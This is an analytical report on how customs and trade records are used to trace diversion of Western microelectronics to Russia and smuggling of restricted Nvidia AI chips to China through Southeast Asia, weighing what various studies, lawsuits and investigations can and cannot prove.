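In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* that it may send a "supplier list" to a company that has never dealt with anyone on it. The company must then look for "red flags" in any deal with a listed supplier and resolve them before shipping. The list itself does not forbid a sale or create a licence requirement.

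Other letters carry more legal weight. BIS sends a company a "red flag" letter when one of its customers may have illegally passed on the type of item it sold that customer. US export rules treat awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a company that ships anyway risks a heavier penalty. BIS uses an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on specific transactions.

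An exporter who finds a company's name in a commercial dataset must ask questions, but the match doesn't count as knowledge that the next order will go to Russia. That seems about right, since the company may have sold Russia something legal or something it bought elsewhere. BIS is less clear about how much checking is enough. If it has listed parties that probably broke the rules, it wants positive information that they have stopped, and a customer's own assurance would hardly qualify.

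BIS did not publish its list. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024), some of the companies on it also appear in the Trade Integrity Project, a public database.

### The Trade Integrity Project

The project is an initiative of the Open-Source Centre, a British research organisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "strongly encourages" companies that trade in common high priority goods to check everyone in a transaction against the project's website. In *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks* (2024), Matthew Axelrod, then the bureau's head of export enforcement, mentioned the project's list alongside the agency's own.

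The Trade Integrity Project built the tool by filtering global trade data for 2023 to keep transactions whose HS codes matched three groups on the priority list: integrated circuits (Tier 1), equipment for making and testing electronics (Tier 4A) and computer-controlled machine tools (Tier 4B). Users can search for a company or download the list of third-country suppliers. The project's home page gives totals of 393,000 shipments, $4.7 billion and 53 jurisdictions, an average of about $12,000 a shipment.

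An exporter could easily overlook the gaps in this method, because BIS describes the tool as covering priority goods in general. The list would omit a trader that sent Russia only radio modules or capacitors in 2023, since those goods belong to Tier 2. It would also omit a company that started trading in 2024. A search with no result is therefore weak evidence that a customer is safe.

The project describes its sources as "publicly available" on one page and as "public and whistleblower data" on another, so BIS may be recommending a tool built partly on leaked filings.

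The project also warns that its data may contain errors and blank fields, and states that it accuses nobody of wrongdoing. It asks users to do their own research before acting against a named company or declining to deal with it. In practice, a distributor with thousands of customers may find it cheaper to drop a listed customer than to investigate, and an honest trader whose name resembles a listed company's would then lose business.

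Other authorities have followed BIS. WorldECR (2025) reported on government guidance, apparently British, that recommends regularly screening against the project's database and two others.

### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments in September 2023. It asked them for data on their exports since 2021 to Russia and to ten places with companies suspected of helping Russia, including Hong Kong, Turkey and Kazakhstan. The companies' own figures could show part of the supply chain before the final sale to Russia.

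In September 2024 the subcommittee's majority staff reported that the four companies' exports to several of these places were significantly higher in 2023 than before the war. A rise in total exports to Hong Kong or Turkey suggests diversion but does not identify any particular diverted chip. The sales that all four companies had blocked since the start of 2024 were better evidence. The companies could evidently find suspect buyers when they looked, and the staff argued that they should have looked sooner. None of the companies audited every distributor each year.

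For Russia's total imports, the staff relied on KSE and copied its miscalculated 2023 average of $932 million. They therefore slightly understated the decline in imports of priority goods, telling the Senate that these were 10% below their pre-sanctions level instead of about 15%.

The staff also cited KSE's count of more than 800,000 transactions in those ten months to argue that officials could not check them all and that companies had to do more. Elina Ribakova of KSE told the subcommittee that banks had contacted the institute soon after its June 2023 report to ask how they could get similar data and which warning signs to look for, but that no chipmaker had been in touch. Banks already have legal duties to detect money laundering, which may explain why they were quicker to see a use for the records.

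The subcommittee's second report, in December 2024, focused on the government. Fortune (2024) reported that the subcommittee's staff called the Commerce Department's efforts to keep advanced chips from Russia and China "inadequate" and said those efforts needed more money.

### Lawsuits against manufacturers

Ukrainian victims of Russian missile and drone attacks have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in federal court in Dallas. They argue that the companies knew or should have known that their buyers were supplying Russia. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Texas Lawbook, the companies had notice from "government agencies, public advisories, forensic investigations and media reporting". Some of those warnings drew on purchased customs records, so the records indirectly support the claim that the companies had been warned.

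The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the suits at a hearing on 19 May 2026, described in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026). Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs must show that the chips in the missiles came from these manufacturers and got there through misconduct. Customs records would not help much with either point, since they seldom name the manufacturer as seller or link a consignment to a weapon. Intel's lawyer added that federal export law preempts claims under state law.

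Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how anyone would know what ordinary care required of a chipmaker. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." The answer is more concrete for sales after July 2024, because BIS had by then recommended, but not required, that exporters check a specific database. The judge promised a ruling in the coming weeks but had apparently not issued one by early December.

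In a newer case, Ukrainian plaintiffs sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of wireless networking equipment, in New York in August 2026. The complaint, DiCello Levitt's *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), includes claims of negligent entrustment and public nuisance. The investigative outlet Hunterbrook used purchased records to study the company and found, in *Ubiquiti*, that the value of Ubiquiti shipments entering Russia rose by 66% after the invasion. The sums are modest, at $4.8 million through 2023 according to Sampson's *When Your Router Goes to War*.

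Hunterbrook's undercover work is more damaging than the customs data because it provides evidence of what sellers were knowingly willing to do, which customs records lack. A reporter posed as a Russian military buyer, and nearly a dozen vendors and distributors agreed to sell banned equipment. Some official distributors offered to ship it to countries such as Turkey even after the customer admitted to being in Russia. This evidence concerns the distributors more than Ubiquiti itself.

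### The Marchenko case

Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen living in Hong Kong, used three shell companies to buy American microdisplays, which have military uses, for customers in Russia. The Justice Department announced in February 2024 that he had pleaded guilty to money laundering and smuggling. The data vendor Sayari then searched Russian customs records for the three companies.

It found at least 2,771 shipments to more than 40 Russian companies, including electronic components, telephone parts and engine parts. Forty-five percent of the goods had codes that BIS treats as essential to Russia's war effort. The records showed that the business went far beyond the microdisplays at the centre of the criminal case, and gave investigators dozens of Russian buyers to examine. They don't prove that every shipment was illegal, since more than half of the goods had other codes and some may not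 have fallen under American law.

Sayari started from names that prosecutors had already made public, and nothing in its account suggests that the prosecutors had used the data. Marchenko's case doesn't show whether a search could have picked out his companies beforehand from among thousands of Hong Kong traders.

The trade data showed no direct shipments from the United States to his companies in Hong Kong, although the crime was smuggling goods from the United States. This gap is unsurprising because American customs releases little information about exports. Prosecutors can use the confidential export declarations instead, but they also need proof of payments and intent. The Department of Justice's complaint dates one of the money-laundering counts from about May 2022 to August 2023, and an import record can at most confirm that goods moved during those months.

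### What sanctions did to Russian importers

Import records are better suited to showing whether a company kept buying after a government sanctioned it. The Institute for Science and International Security checked this for the 50 largest Russian importers in its records of Chinese chip exports from May 2022 to the end of 2023. Fifteen were under sanctions, 14 of them by the United States. Seven of the fifteen kept importing from China after they were sanctioned, buying more than $35 million of restricted chips, while only two stopped.

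The other six were sanctioned in 2024, after the data ends, so the result is two out of nine rather than two out of fifteen, but that is still poor. SMT-Ailogik was sanctioned in May 2023 but did more than $5 million of business between June and October. The evidence is weaker for VNIIR Progress, which makes anti-jamming equipment for Russian drones and missiles. The United States sanctioned it only two months before the records end, and goods it had already ordered may have been on their way.

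The institute's method probably makes sanctions look less effective than they were. It chose the companies with the highest total imports over the whole period, so a company that stopped buying early was less likely to be included. It also counted a company as still buying even if its purchases had shrunk. But the two companies it counted as having stopped may have kept buying under other names.

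American sanctions can't compel a Moscow importer or a Shenzhen trader to obey, so they work largely by frightening banks and other businesses that need dollars. An executive order in December 2023 greatly strengthened the threat against foreign banks, but the institute's data end days later, too soon to show much of its effect.

India's monthly exports to Russia of Tier 3A priority goods, which include navigation equipment and digital cameras, rose from a typical $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a KSE study by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026). By September they had fallen to $7 million. The US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly warned Indian banks about such business in July. The warning is a plausible cause of the fall, although sellers could also have begun to declare another destination.

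### Whether replacement firms make blocking futile

A blacklisted seller can return under a new name. In a 2026 case study, the open-source research site OSINTFlow traced shipments of STM32 microcontrollers, general-purpose STMicroelectronics chips that have turned up in Russian drones. One Hong Kong supplier, Ruideli Technology, dates from 1 August 2023. Its first recorded transaction with its largest Russian customer was on 9 October, ten weeks later, and the vendors' data now link it to 2,019 transactions. Nothing suggests that Ruideli replaced a blocked company, but a replacement company could start trading just as quickly, and it would not appear on a list of the previous year's suppliers.

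Blocking a company can be worthwhile even if a new one replaces it. The new company has to open a bank account and persuade distributors to sell to it, and meanwhile the Russian buyer waits or pays someone else more. Extra intermediaries are one likely reason for the steep rise in the prices of some American chips that KSE found in 2023. Risinger and colleagues add that Russia has struggled to replace its Western suppliers of integrated circuits. In 2021 it bought about $20 million of these a month from the Netherlands, and Hong Kong, now the largest reported source, hardly makes up for that loss alone.

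These figures reflect all the controls together, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from blacklists. A fair test would compare the price of the same part number before and after the authorities blocked its main supplier. On present evidence, blacklisting companies probably makes the trade slower and more expensive, but it does not stop it.

Investigators might achieve more by following the buyers. Two Russian importers, EKB and Aisi-Tsentr, account for 65% of Ruideli's recorded transactions and 84% of those recorded for E-Hopping, another Hong Kong company founded in 2023. If the Russian records were complete, anyone watching those two importers could spot a new supplier at its first delivery.

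### KSE's change of source

The Russian transaction records available through unofficial channels are incomplete after 2023. Risinger and colleagues therefore use the exports to Russia that other countries report to UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, and add Chinese customs figures for 2025.

| | Russian transaction records to 2023 | Partners' reported exports |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | named | no entry |
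| Seller | named, with location | no entry |
| Producer or brand | often given | no entry |
| Country of manufacture | given | no entry |
| Place of dispatch | given | roughly, the reporting country |
| Product detail | ten-digit code and description | six-digit code |

The hypothetical microcontrollers from Istanbul would now appear only as part of a monthly Turkish total, if Turkey counted them as exports to Russia at all. Nobody could tell from that total that they carried an American brand or that a Hong Kong company had sold them. These figures therefore cannot be used to update KSE's earlier finding that almost half of Russia's priority goods came from Western producers.

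The totals are also too low. The countries with usable data supply 97–98% of Russia's total imports, but some of the missing ones specialise in rerouted goods. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's priority goods in 2023, reports no figures by product. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024, and Thailand's stop in February 2025, after its highest month on record. Risinger and colleagues compared the two sources where both exist and found that exporters under-report this trade by more than freight and insurance costs can explain. China and Hong Kong seem to contribute substantially to the gap.

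This affects the tracker's main finding, that the value of Russia's imports of priority goods has been down by more than half for an extended period. KSE's Russian records showed these imports only about 15% below the pre-war level in the first ten months of 2023. Unless the trade collapsed later, much of the apparent fall comes from switching to exporters' figures, as with the US Commerce Department's 2022 claim that Russia's chip supply had fallen by 70%. KSE plans to look at prices and volumes in later editions, which may help settle how well the controls work.

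Mainland China accounts for about 75% of the priority goods that partners report sending to Russia, far more than any other country. In KSE's Russian records for 2023, 53% of such goods left from the mainland, but the difference between the two figures does not show that China's share has jumped since then. In partners' figures, the share was already climbing towards 75% in 2023, and if those figures leave out Hong Kong or the Emirates, every other country's share rises. The 75% figure also does not show whose products the goods are.

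The partners' figures are still good for some purposes. They show sharp changes such as India's, and they leave little doubt that China is the main supplier of priority goods as a whole, although Hong Kong ranks first for integrated circuits. These figures are better than Russian import records for tracing goods that disappear while crossing Russia to a neighbouring country, because the exporting country has counted them. Risinger and colleagues found that the Baltic states, Poland, Finland and Sweden were among those most likely to redirect exports to Russia's customs-union partners, although the amounts were not always large enough to suggest that Russia was the real destination.

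### Russian rows since 2024

Vendors still sell some recent Russian records. OSINTFlow bought access to two platforms, TradeSparq and 52WMB, and covered January 2022 to May 2026. It estimates that the companies it studied shipped more than 300,000 STM32-related components worth over $2.5 million, with shipments peaking in 2023 and declining afterwards. It treats the decline as a fall in activity, but given what KSE found about the records, it could just as well be that the vendors received fewer of them.

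The details support that doubt. OSINTFlow's example of a specific STM32 delivery by E-Hopping dates from November 2023. For 2025 it found only five E-Hopping transactions, all for aluminium electrolytic capacitors, totalling about 100,000 pieces and 994 kg. These are neither microcontrollers nor the kinds of capacitor on the priority list. Because the rows name a buyer, a seller and a product, they can prove that a company was still supplying Russia in 2025. But an absence of rows proves very little, and the rows are not a sound basis for calculating a national total or a market share.

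Captured weapons are now better evidence of when chips were supplied than they were in 2022, when many of the chips in them were years old. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported on 26 November that a Geran-4 drone shot down over the Kyiv region held American chips dated March 2026. If the date codes are genuine, the chips were in a Russian drone over Ukraine about eight months after they were made. Three years earlier, a researcher could have searched the Russian import records for the companies that might have sold them.

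## 2024 to 2026: Nvidia chips in Vietnamese, Indian and Malaysian export records

Nobody outside the Chinese government can search Chinese imports in the same way. Vendors have no Chinese records with company names after 2018, and similar records for Hong Kong do not seem to be for sale. Investigators tracing Nvidia's AI processors therefore search the export records of countries the chips pass through, mainly Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They look for the names of restricted chips, then for an earlier import of the same chips by the same company. The method works but finds few shipments; a study published in September 2026 found 50 in three years.

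### Searching by chip name

Product codes are a poor starting point because they are too broad. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a market study, places graphics processing units (GPUs), which include Nvidia's AI processors, mainly under the six-digit code 8473.30. That code also covers ordinary computer parts, including gaming cards. Panjiva's profile of Vietnam suggests that Vietnamese exporters alone have sent more than 10 million recorded shipments of all kinds to Hong Kong. Researchers therefore search the description field for "A100" or "H100", two Nvidia processors that exporters need an American licence to send to China. A careful search also includes the model numbers of servers built around these chips, because an exporter may name the machine but not the processor.

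Vietnamese records suit this method because their descriptions can be detailed. One row in a sample from the vendor Vietnam Export Data covers a circuit board sent to Hong Kong in April 2024. The description gives a part number, a serial number, the board's use in a textile machine and a code for Japanese origin.

A record can match a chip's name without involving a controlled chip. "A100" can be part of the model number of something unrelated, and a search for "H20" also returns every H200, which has faced stricter controls. The H20 is a weaker processor that Nvidia designed for China, and *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, describes it as mostly exempt from American controls. The H200 was barred from sale to China until December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it there (The Wire China, 2026). An H200 leaving Vietnam for Shenzhen would still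 be suspicious today, because the licensing policy that followed favours only chips sent directly from the United States.

Whether a shipment needed a US export licence can depend on its date as much as on the chip model. According to a US Department of Justice court filing, the main threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800, and the controls cover Hong Kong and Macau as well as mainland China. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia also made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same score but slower connections between chips. It could sell the A800 to China until late October 2023, when the US government extended the licence requirement to that chip. Sending an A800 from Vietnam to Hong Kong in June 2023 was therefore probably legal, but the same shipment a year later needed a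 licence.

### Linking an export to an earlier import

An export row shows that a company declared chips for export to China. An earlier import record for the same company suggests that the export description was accurate, and it may name the original seller. If both rows contain the same serial number, the researcher has traced a particular chip across two borders.

Another row from Vietnam Export Data, for an LCD screen sent to Hong Kong, comes close to providing such a link. Its description includes a "TK" number, which apparently identifies an earlier customs declaration (*tờ khai* in Vietnamese) and the relevant line on it. With a similar reference on a shipment of processors, researchers could find the matching import directly. Without one, they have to look for the same company importing and later exporting the same model in similar quantities.

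C4ADS, which had used Panjiva's Chinese records to study trade with North Korea, found an early example while helping the New York Times with an investigation published on 4 August 2024. A Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan, and the import records marked the servers as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company also sent "similar server hardware" to a consignee in Beijing.

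The same company appears on both legs, but the servers may have been different. Manufacturers sell one model of server with various processors, so a machine that looks similar in the records could have contained chips that were legal in China. C4ADS did not name the Vietnamese company or the Beijing consignee in its announcement, or give the number of servers on either leg, which makes the finding hard for others to check. The finding was a good reason to investigate the company, but it did not prove that restricted chips had reached Beijing.

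In a different trade that October, Bloomberg used data from ImportGenius and another vendor, NBD, to trace Nvidia chips from Malaysia to Shreya Life Sciences, a little-known pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, and on to Russia (Law, 2024, *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia*). Shreya's line of business was also evidence, because a drug company has little obvious reason to import AI processors and re-export them. A Vietnamese electronics company doing the same would look much less odd.

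### Etron Vietnam and ELB International

All Eyes on Wagner, an open-source research project, and its partner INPACT published a more detailed study in May 2025. They found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, with a combined declared value of $642,060, and described four of the shipments individually.

In two of these shipments, Etron Vietnam Technologies exported eight A100s in July 2024 and sixteen in October to ELB International, a company incorporated in Hong Kong in 2019. According to a press article that AEOW/INPACT cite, ELB is a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a large electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai, which set it up to buy electronics and expand abroad. The evidence connecting Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron comes from websites. IPC, an electronics trade association, links Etron Vietnam to the site of a Chinese company called Etron Global,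 and Suzhou Etron's site has the same page.

The shipper and the consignee share a website, so they probably belong to one group. A shared website is weaker evidence than a list of shareholders, but ownership is easy to check because Hong Kong companies have to file their shareholders' names and companies listed in Shanghai name their main subsidiaries in their annual reports.

Etron Vietnam can hardly argue that it didn't know its customer if the two are affiliates. The declared value would also be less informative, since a group can set the prices its subsidiaries charge each other. The offence, if there was one, may have begun before the chips left Vietnam, because American licence requirements also apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Delivering the A100s to a Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam may therefore already have needed a licence.

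The evidence for the import is weaker here than in C4ADS's case. AEOW/INPACT report that Vietnam gets A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan, but they do not identify an import by Etron Vietnam itself. Etron Vietnam could have bought the chips from another Vietnamese company or removed them from servers it already had.

An electronics manufacturer might also send GPUs to an affiliate for innocent reasons, such as returning faulty chips to whoever bought them or having them repaired. Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong, has repair firms that handle up to 500 smuggled Nvidia chips a month, according to Particle.news' *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China*. That figure comes from a news aggregator and concerns chips already in China, so it shows only that the skills exist nearby. A repair might still need a licence, but if the chips later went back to Vietnam,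 it would be a mistake to count the shipment as Chinese procurement.

The quantities make returns less likely. AI servers typically hold eight processors, so eight and sixteen A100s would fill one server and then two, whereas broken chips would more often come in irregular numbers. The full description might show whether the chips were returns if it included "100% new" or a word such as "repair". A researcher could also look for a shipment of the same number of chips in the opposite direction a few weeks later.

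A Hong Kong consignee may also be buying for someone outside China. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026 by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, identified several Chinese resellers that claim to supply restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. The final destination affects estimates of how much computing power China has gained, but it hardly affects the legality of the first shipment, because sending an A100 to Hong Kong requires a licence wherever it goes next. ELB's link to a mainland manufacturer makes a Chinese destination more likely, but the Vietnamese records cover the shipments only as far as Hong Kong.

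### The Malaysian forwarder

The other two shipments that AEOW/INPACT describe left Malaysia in February and March 2025. The shipper was United Despatch Agent, a Malaysian logistics firm that specialises in electronics, and the consignee was Chengdu Huo Feng Technology. Malaysia Airlines flew the goods to China.

AEOW/INPACT think United Despatch was acting as a freight forwarder and found no information about the actual Malaysian supplier. They add that United Despatch's involvement gives the deal "a layer of plausible deniability". It may have had that effect, but forwarders routinely appear as shippers on carriers' waybills, so the supplier need not have planned it.

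Someone with the same data could test whether a forwarder is a front by checking its other shipments. An ordinary agent ships many kinds of goods for many customers, so its name will also appear on shipments unrelated to AI. A front set up to hide a seller is more likely to have a short history and only one or two consignees. The test can fail when a real forwarder also trades for itself, as the head of the Moscow logistics firm Novelco did through a company in Istanbul. Malaysian customs could get a better answer by asking United Despatch for the house waybill or the invoice, either of which should name its customer.

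Both descriptions are hard to interpret. One consignment was an "A100 GPU baseboard", which AEOW/INPACT take to mean a single A100 card. But The Wire China, in its account of another smuggling case, explains that baseboards are circuit boards that connect up to eight GPUs. The row could represent eight processors or an empty board. Its weight and declared value would help show which, since a board with eight GPUs and their heat sinks is many times heavier than one card.

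The other consignment was described as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that does not exist. GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards, and the H100 is a data-centre processor. AEOW/INPACT suggest that someone may have used the wrong label to disguise restricted H100s. That seems unlikely, because anyone trying to hide an H100 would leave "H100" off the label. A clerk who knew GeForce as the name of Nvidia's graphics cards could easily have made this mistake. The box may also have held a gaming card with the wrong model number on the record. Only someone who opened the box or saw the invoice could tell which part of the description was correct.

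On the import side, AEOW/INPACT found that Beehive Tech Solutions, a Mumbai company, sent A100s to several Malaysian companies in 2024, including another logistics firm. Indian companies had bought A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch, again through Taiwan. Together, the records suggest a route from Taiwan through India and Malaysia to Chengdu.

Each leg of this route is plausible, but nothing in the study connects Beehive or its Malaysian customers to United Despatch beyond a shared country and type of chip. Beehive's customers may have installed their A100s in Malaysian data centres, and the goods that went to Chengdu may have come from someone else. The detour through India is still odd, because a Malaysian buyer would normally expect to get chips more cheaply from Taiwan or Singapore, without an Indian reseller's margin. That is reason to investigate Beehive's customers, but not enough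 evidence to accuse them of anything.

### The buyer in Chengdu

AEOW/INPACT could not trace Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, although its address is in the city's High-Tech Zone. This may be because customs records give a Chinese company's name in Latin letters, and several different Chinese names can be spelled "Huo Feng". Searching the Chinese company register for each plausible set of characters might find the company. If none matches, the name may be a front or a misspelling.

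The study also suggests that the chips could "likely benefit" an AI computing centre in the city, for which Huawei and other companies signed contracts in May 2022. The only connection given is a shared district, which is almost no evidence about who used the chips, because a high-tech zone contains a great many companies. Huawei also designs its own AI processors, so it has less need of smuggled Nvidia chips than most Chinese companies.

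The quantities weaken the suggestion further. AEOW/INPACT put the centre's computing power at 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations a second. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, it equals about 960 A100s, so a full baseboard of eight would have added less than 1%. A small reseller, a university laboratory or a start-up seems a more likely buyer of one or two boards.

Chinese procurement documents are much better evidence of who uses the chips. In its work with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 of them and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations buying restricted Nvidia chips. Costello (2026), at WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and mapped a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products openly.

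C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), often as part of much larger orders and from regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. In one case, a state research institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform from a supplier that Nvidia had not authorised as a distributor. Some of the documents are weaker evidence, such as a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards that had not yet led to a contract.

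These documents name the buyer, the chip and often the Chinese seller, but not the foreign source. The Vietnamese and Malaysian export records name the foreign source but not the final buyer. Nobody has yet published a case that matches a chip in a university's contract to a particular shipment from Southeast Asia. A serial number found in both sets of records would establish a match, as would a consignee that also appears as a supplier in Chinese tenders. Searching the tenders for a consignee is easy enough to be worth doing whenever a new one is found.

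### The 50 shipments in *Covert Compute*

In the largest count of this kind, *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The report also examines who owns Megaspeed, a far larger importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

The average shipment was worth $268,000. To judge what that buys, it helps to know the price of an AI server, and several smuggling investigations provide one:

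- Sharetronic, a Chinese company, sold 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Chinese invoices described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*.
- In an American case from March 2026, summarised in BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants ordered 750 servers for about $170 million.
- A company called Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards in October 2024, according to The Wire China.
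- Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

| Goods | Number | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments found by AEOW/INPACT | 6 | $642,060 | $107,000 |
| H100 baseboards from Lenovo | 60 | $10.8 million | $180,000 |
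| Servers in the March 2026 case | 750 | $170 million | $227,000 |
| **Shipments found by C4ADS** | 50 | $13.4 million | $268,000 |
| Sharetronic's servers | 308 | $92 million | $299,000 |
| Servers seized in Malaysia | 30 | $12.2 million | $407,000 |

C4ADS's average shipment value is about the price of one eight-processor server. At the server prices in the table, the 50 shipments would amount to 33 to 59 servers, or roughly 260 to 470 processors. The true number could be higher if exporters understated the value, or if many of the chips were older, cheaper A100s.

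An average can also combine very different shipments. Forty consignments of a single $30,000 card and ten consignments of four servers each would come to $13.2 million, nearly the same total. An innocent explanation is much more believable for one card, which could be a faulty part, a sample or a developer's own equipment, than for four servers, which are almost certainly a purchase.

AEOW/INPACT's average of $107,000 is well below the price of a server, as expected for loose chips, but the declared values still look low. The chips in C4ADS's Chinese contracts cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 24 A100s from Etron Vietnam alone would be worth about $730,000, more than the declared value of all six shipments. Resellers' margins inside China may account for the difference, the contracts may have included more expensive models, or the exporters may have declared too little.

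Adding the two studies' shipment counts would be wrong because the studies cover the same countries and overlapping dates, and some of AEOW/INPACT's six shipments may be among C4ADS's 50.

If ten of C4ADS's 50 shipments turned out to be returns or chips that were legal to export at the time, the other forty would still be good evidence that restricted chips were reaching China through these countries. The procurement contracts independently support that conclusion. Such errors would be far more serious in a claim about one company, so accusing a particular exporter requires checking the model, the date and the possibility of a return for that exporter's own shipments.

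The records are much less useful for measuring the size of the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of at least 290,000 H100s into China through 2025, and C4ADS's 50 shipments would be less than 0.2% of that. Single deals can be larger than everything the export searches have found. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* recounts that a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of an April 2024 shipment of more than 2,000 Nvidia chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to the mainland. Vietnamese or Malaysian export records would not include that shipment. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors said a scheme had sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Etron Vietnam's second shipment, of sixteen, left in October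 2024.

C4ADS acknowledges that its total almost certainly understates the trade, because it counts only chips named in the available documents. A competent smuggler would not write "A100" on a customs form, and the people who do are often careless, unaware of the rules or doing nothing wrong. A search by chip name is therefore likely to overrepresent small and innocent cases relative to serious ones.

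A search for "H100" would have missed the 30 servers that Malaysian customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026, before they could leave for another Asian country. The paperwork described them as electric components. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, so the sender had a reason not to mention the processors. This one consignment was worth nearly as much as C4ADS's 50 combined. According to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026), officials have not named the chips' maker, the country they came from or their destination, so nobody can yet say that they were going to China.

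Other shipments may not appear in Malaysia's records as exports to China under any description. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A search of Malaysian exports to China would miss any such shipments, even with a complete list of chip names and server models.

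## 2025 and 2026: import records of large AI-server buyers in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian import declarations tend to describe Nvidia hardware more fully than the region's export declarations do. Smugglers have good reason to disguise AI servers leaving Malaysia, but until 19 November 2026 American rules generally let Malaysian companies import them openly. Since 2025 reporters have used import declarations to total what the biggest buyers received and compare that with the equipment in their data centres. The recorded imports of the best-known buyer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, exceed Nvidia's own count by about 50,000 processors.

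### Speedmatrix and its supplier

In October 2025, the New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed, reprinted in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). The reporters obtained Malaysian import records from ImportGenius, although Malaysia is not on the vendor's public list of countries. The records showed nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products going to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in early 2024. Deliveries began in mid-2024, with about $1 billion of goods arriving in the first three months and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine.

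Most of them came from Aivres, a California server maker. The shipper was an American company on paper, but according to WireScreen's corporate data it is the US subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese technology company on the Entity List since 2023 for trying to acquire American technology for military supercomputers. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres can still buy Nvidia chips freely because it operates as a US company.

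The consignee's ownership raises similar doubts. Megaspeed used to be the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include the Chinese central government. According to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. C4ADS concluded in September 2026 that the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

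Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported hardware worth about 800 times that amount, so someone else evidently provided the money. That could be innocent, since cloud companies often borrow against contracts with future customers, but import records don't show who paid.

### Bloomberg's larger total

Bloomberg published a much higher figure in December 2025, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from another vendor, Big Trade Data. Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 processors, by November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half of the processors were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

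Bloomberg's total is $2.6 billion higher than the Times's, and the two are hard to reconcile. A $787 million batch that arrived in November 2025, after the Times had published, explains less than a third of the difference, and Indonesian imports may explain some of the rest. But Cryptopolitan also reports that Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for the region was due to start. If "most" refers to value, Megaspeed bought more than $2.3 billion of goods in those six weeks, but the Times found only about $1 billion over the nine months that included them. ImportGenius's records were probably incomplete, or some of the goods went to a consignee that the Times did not count.

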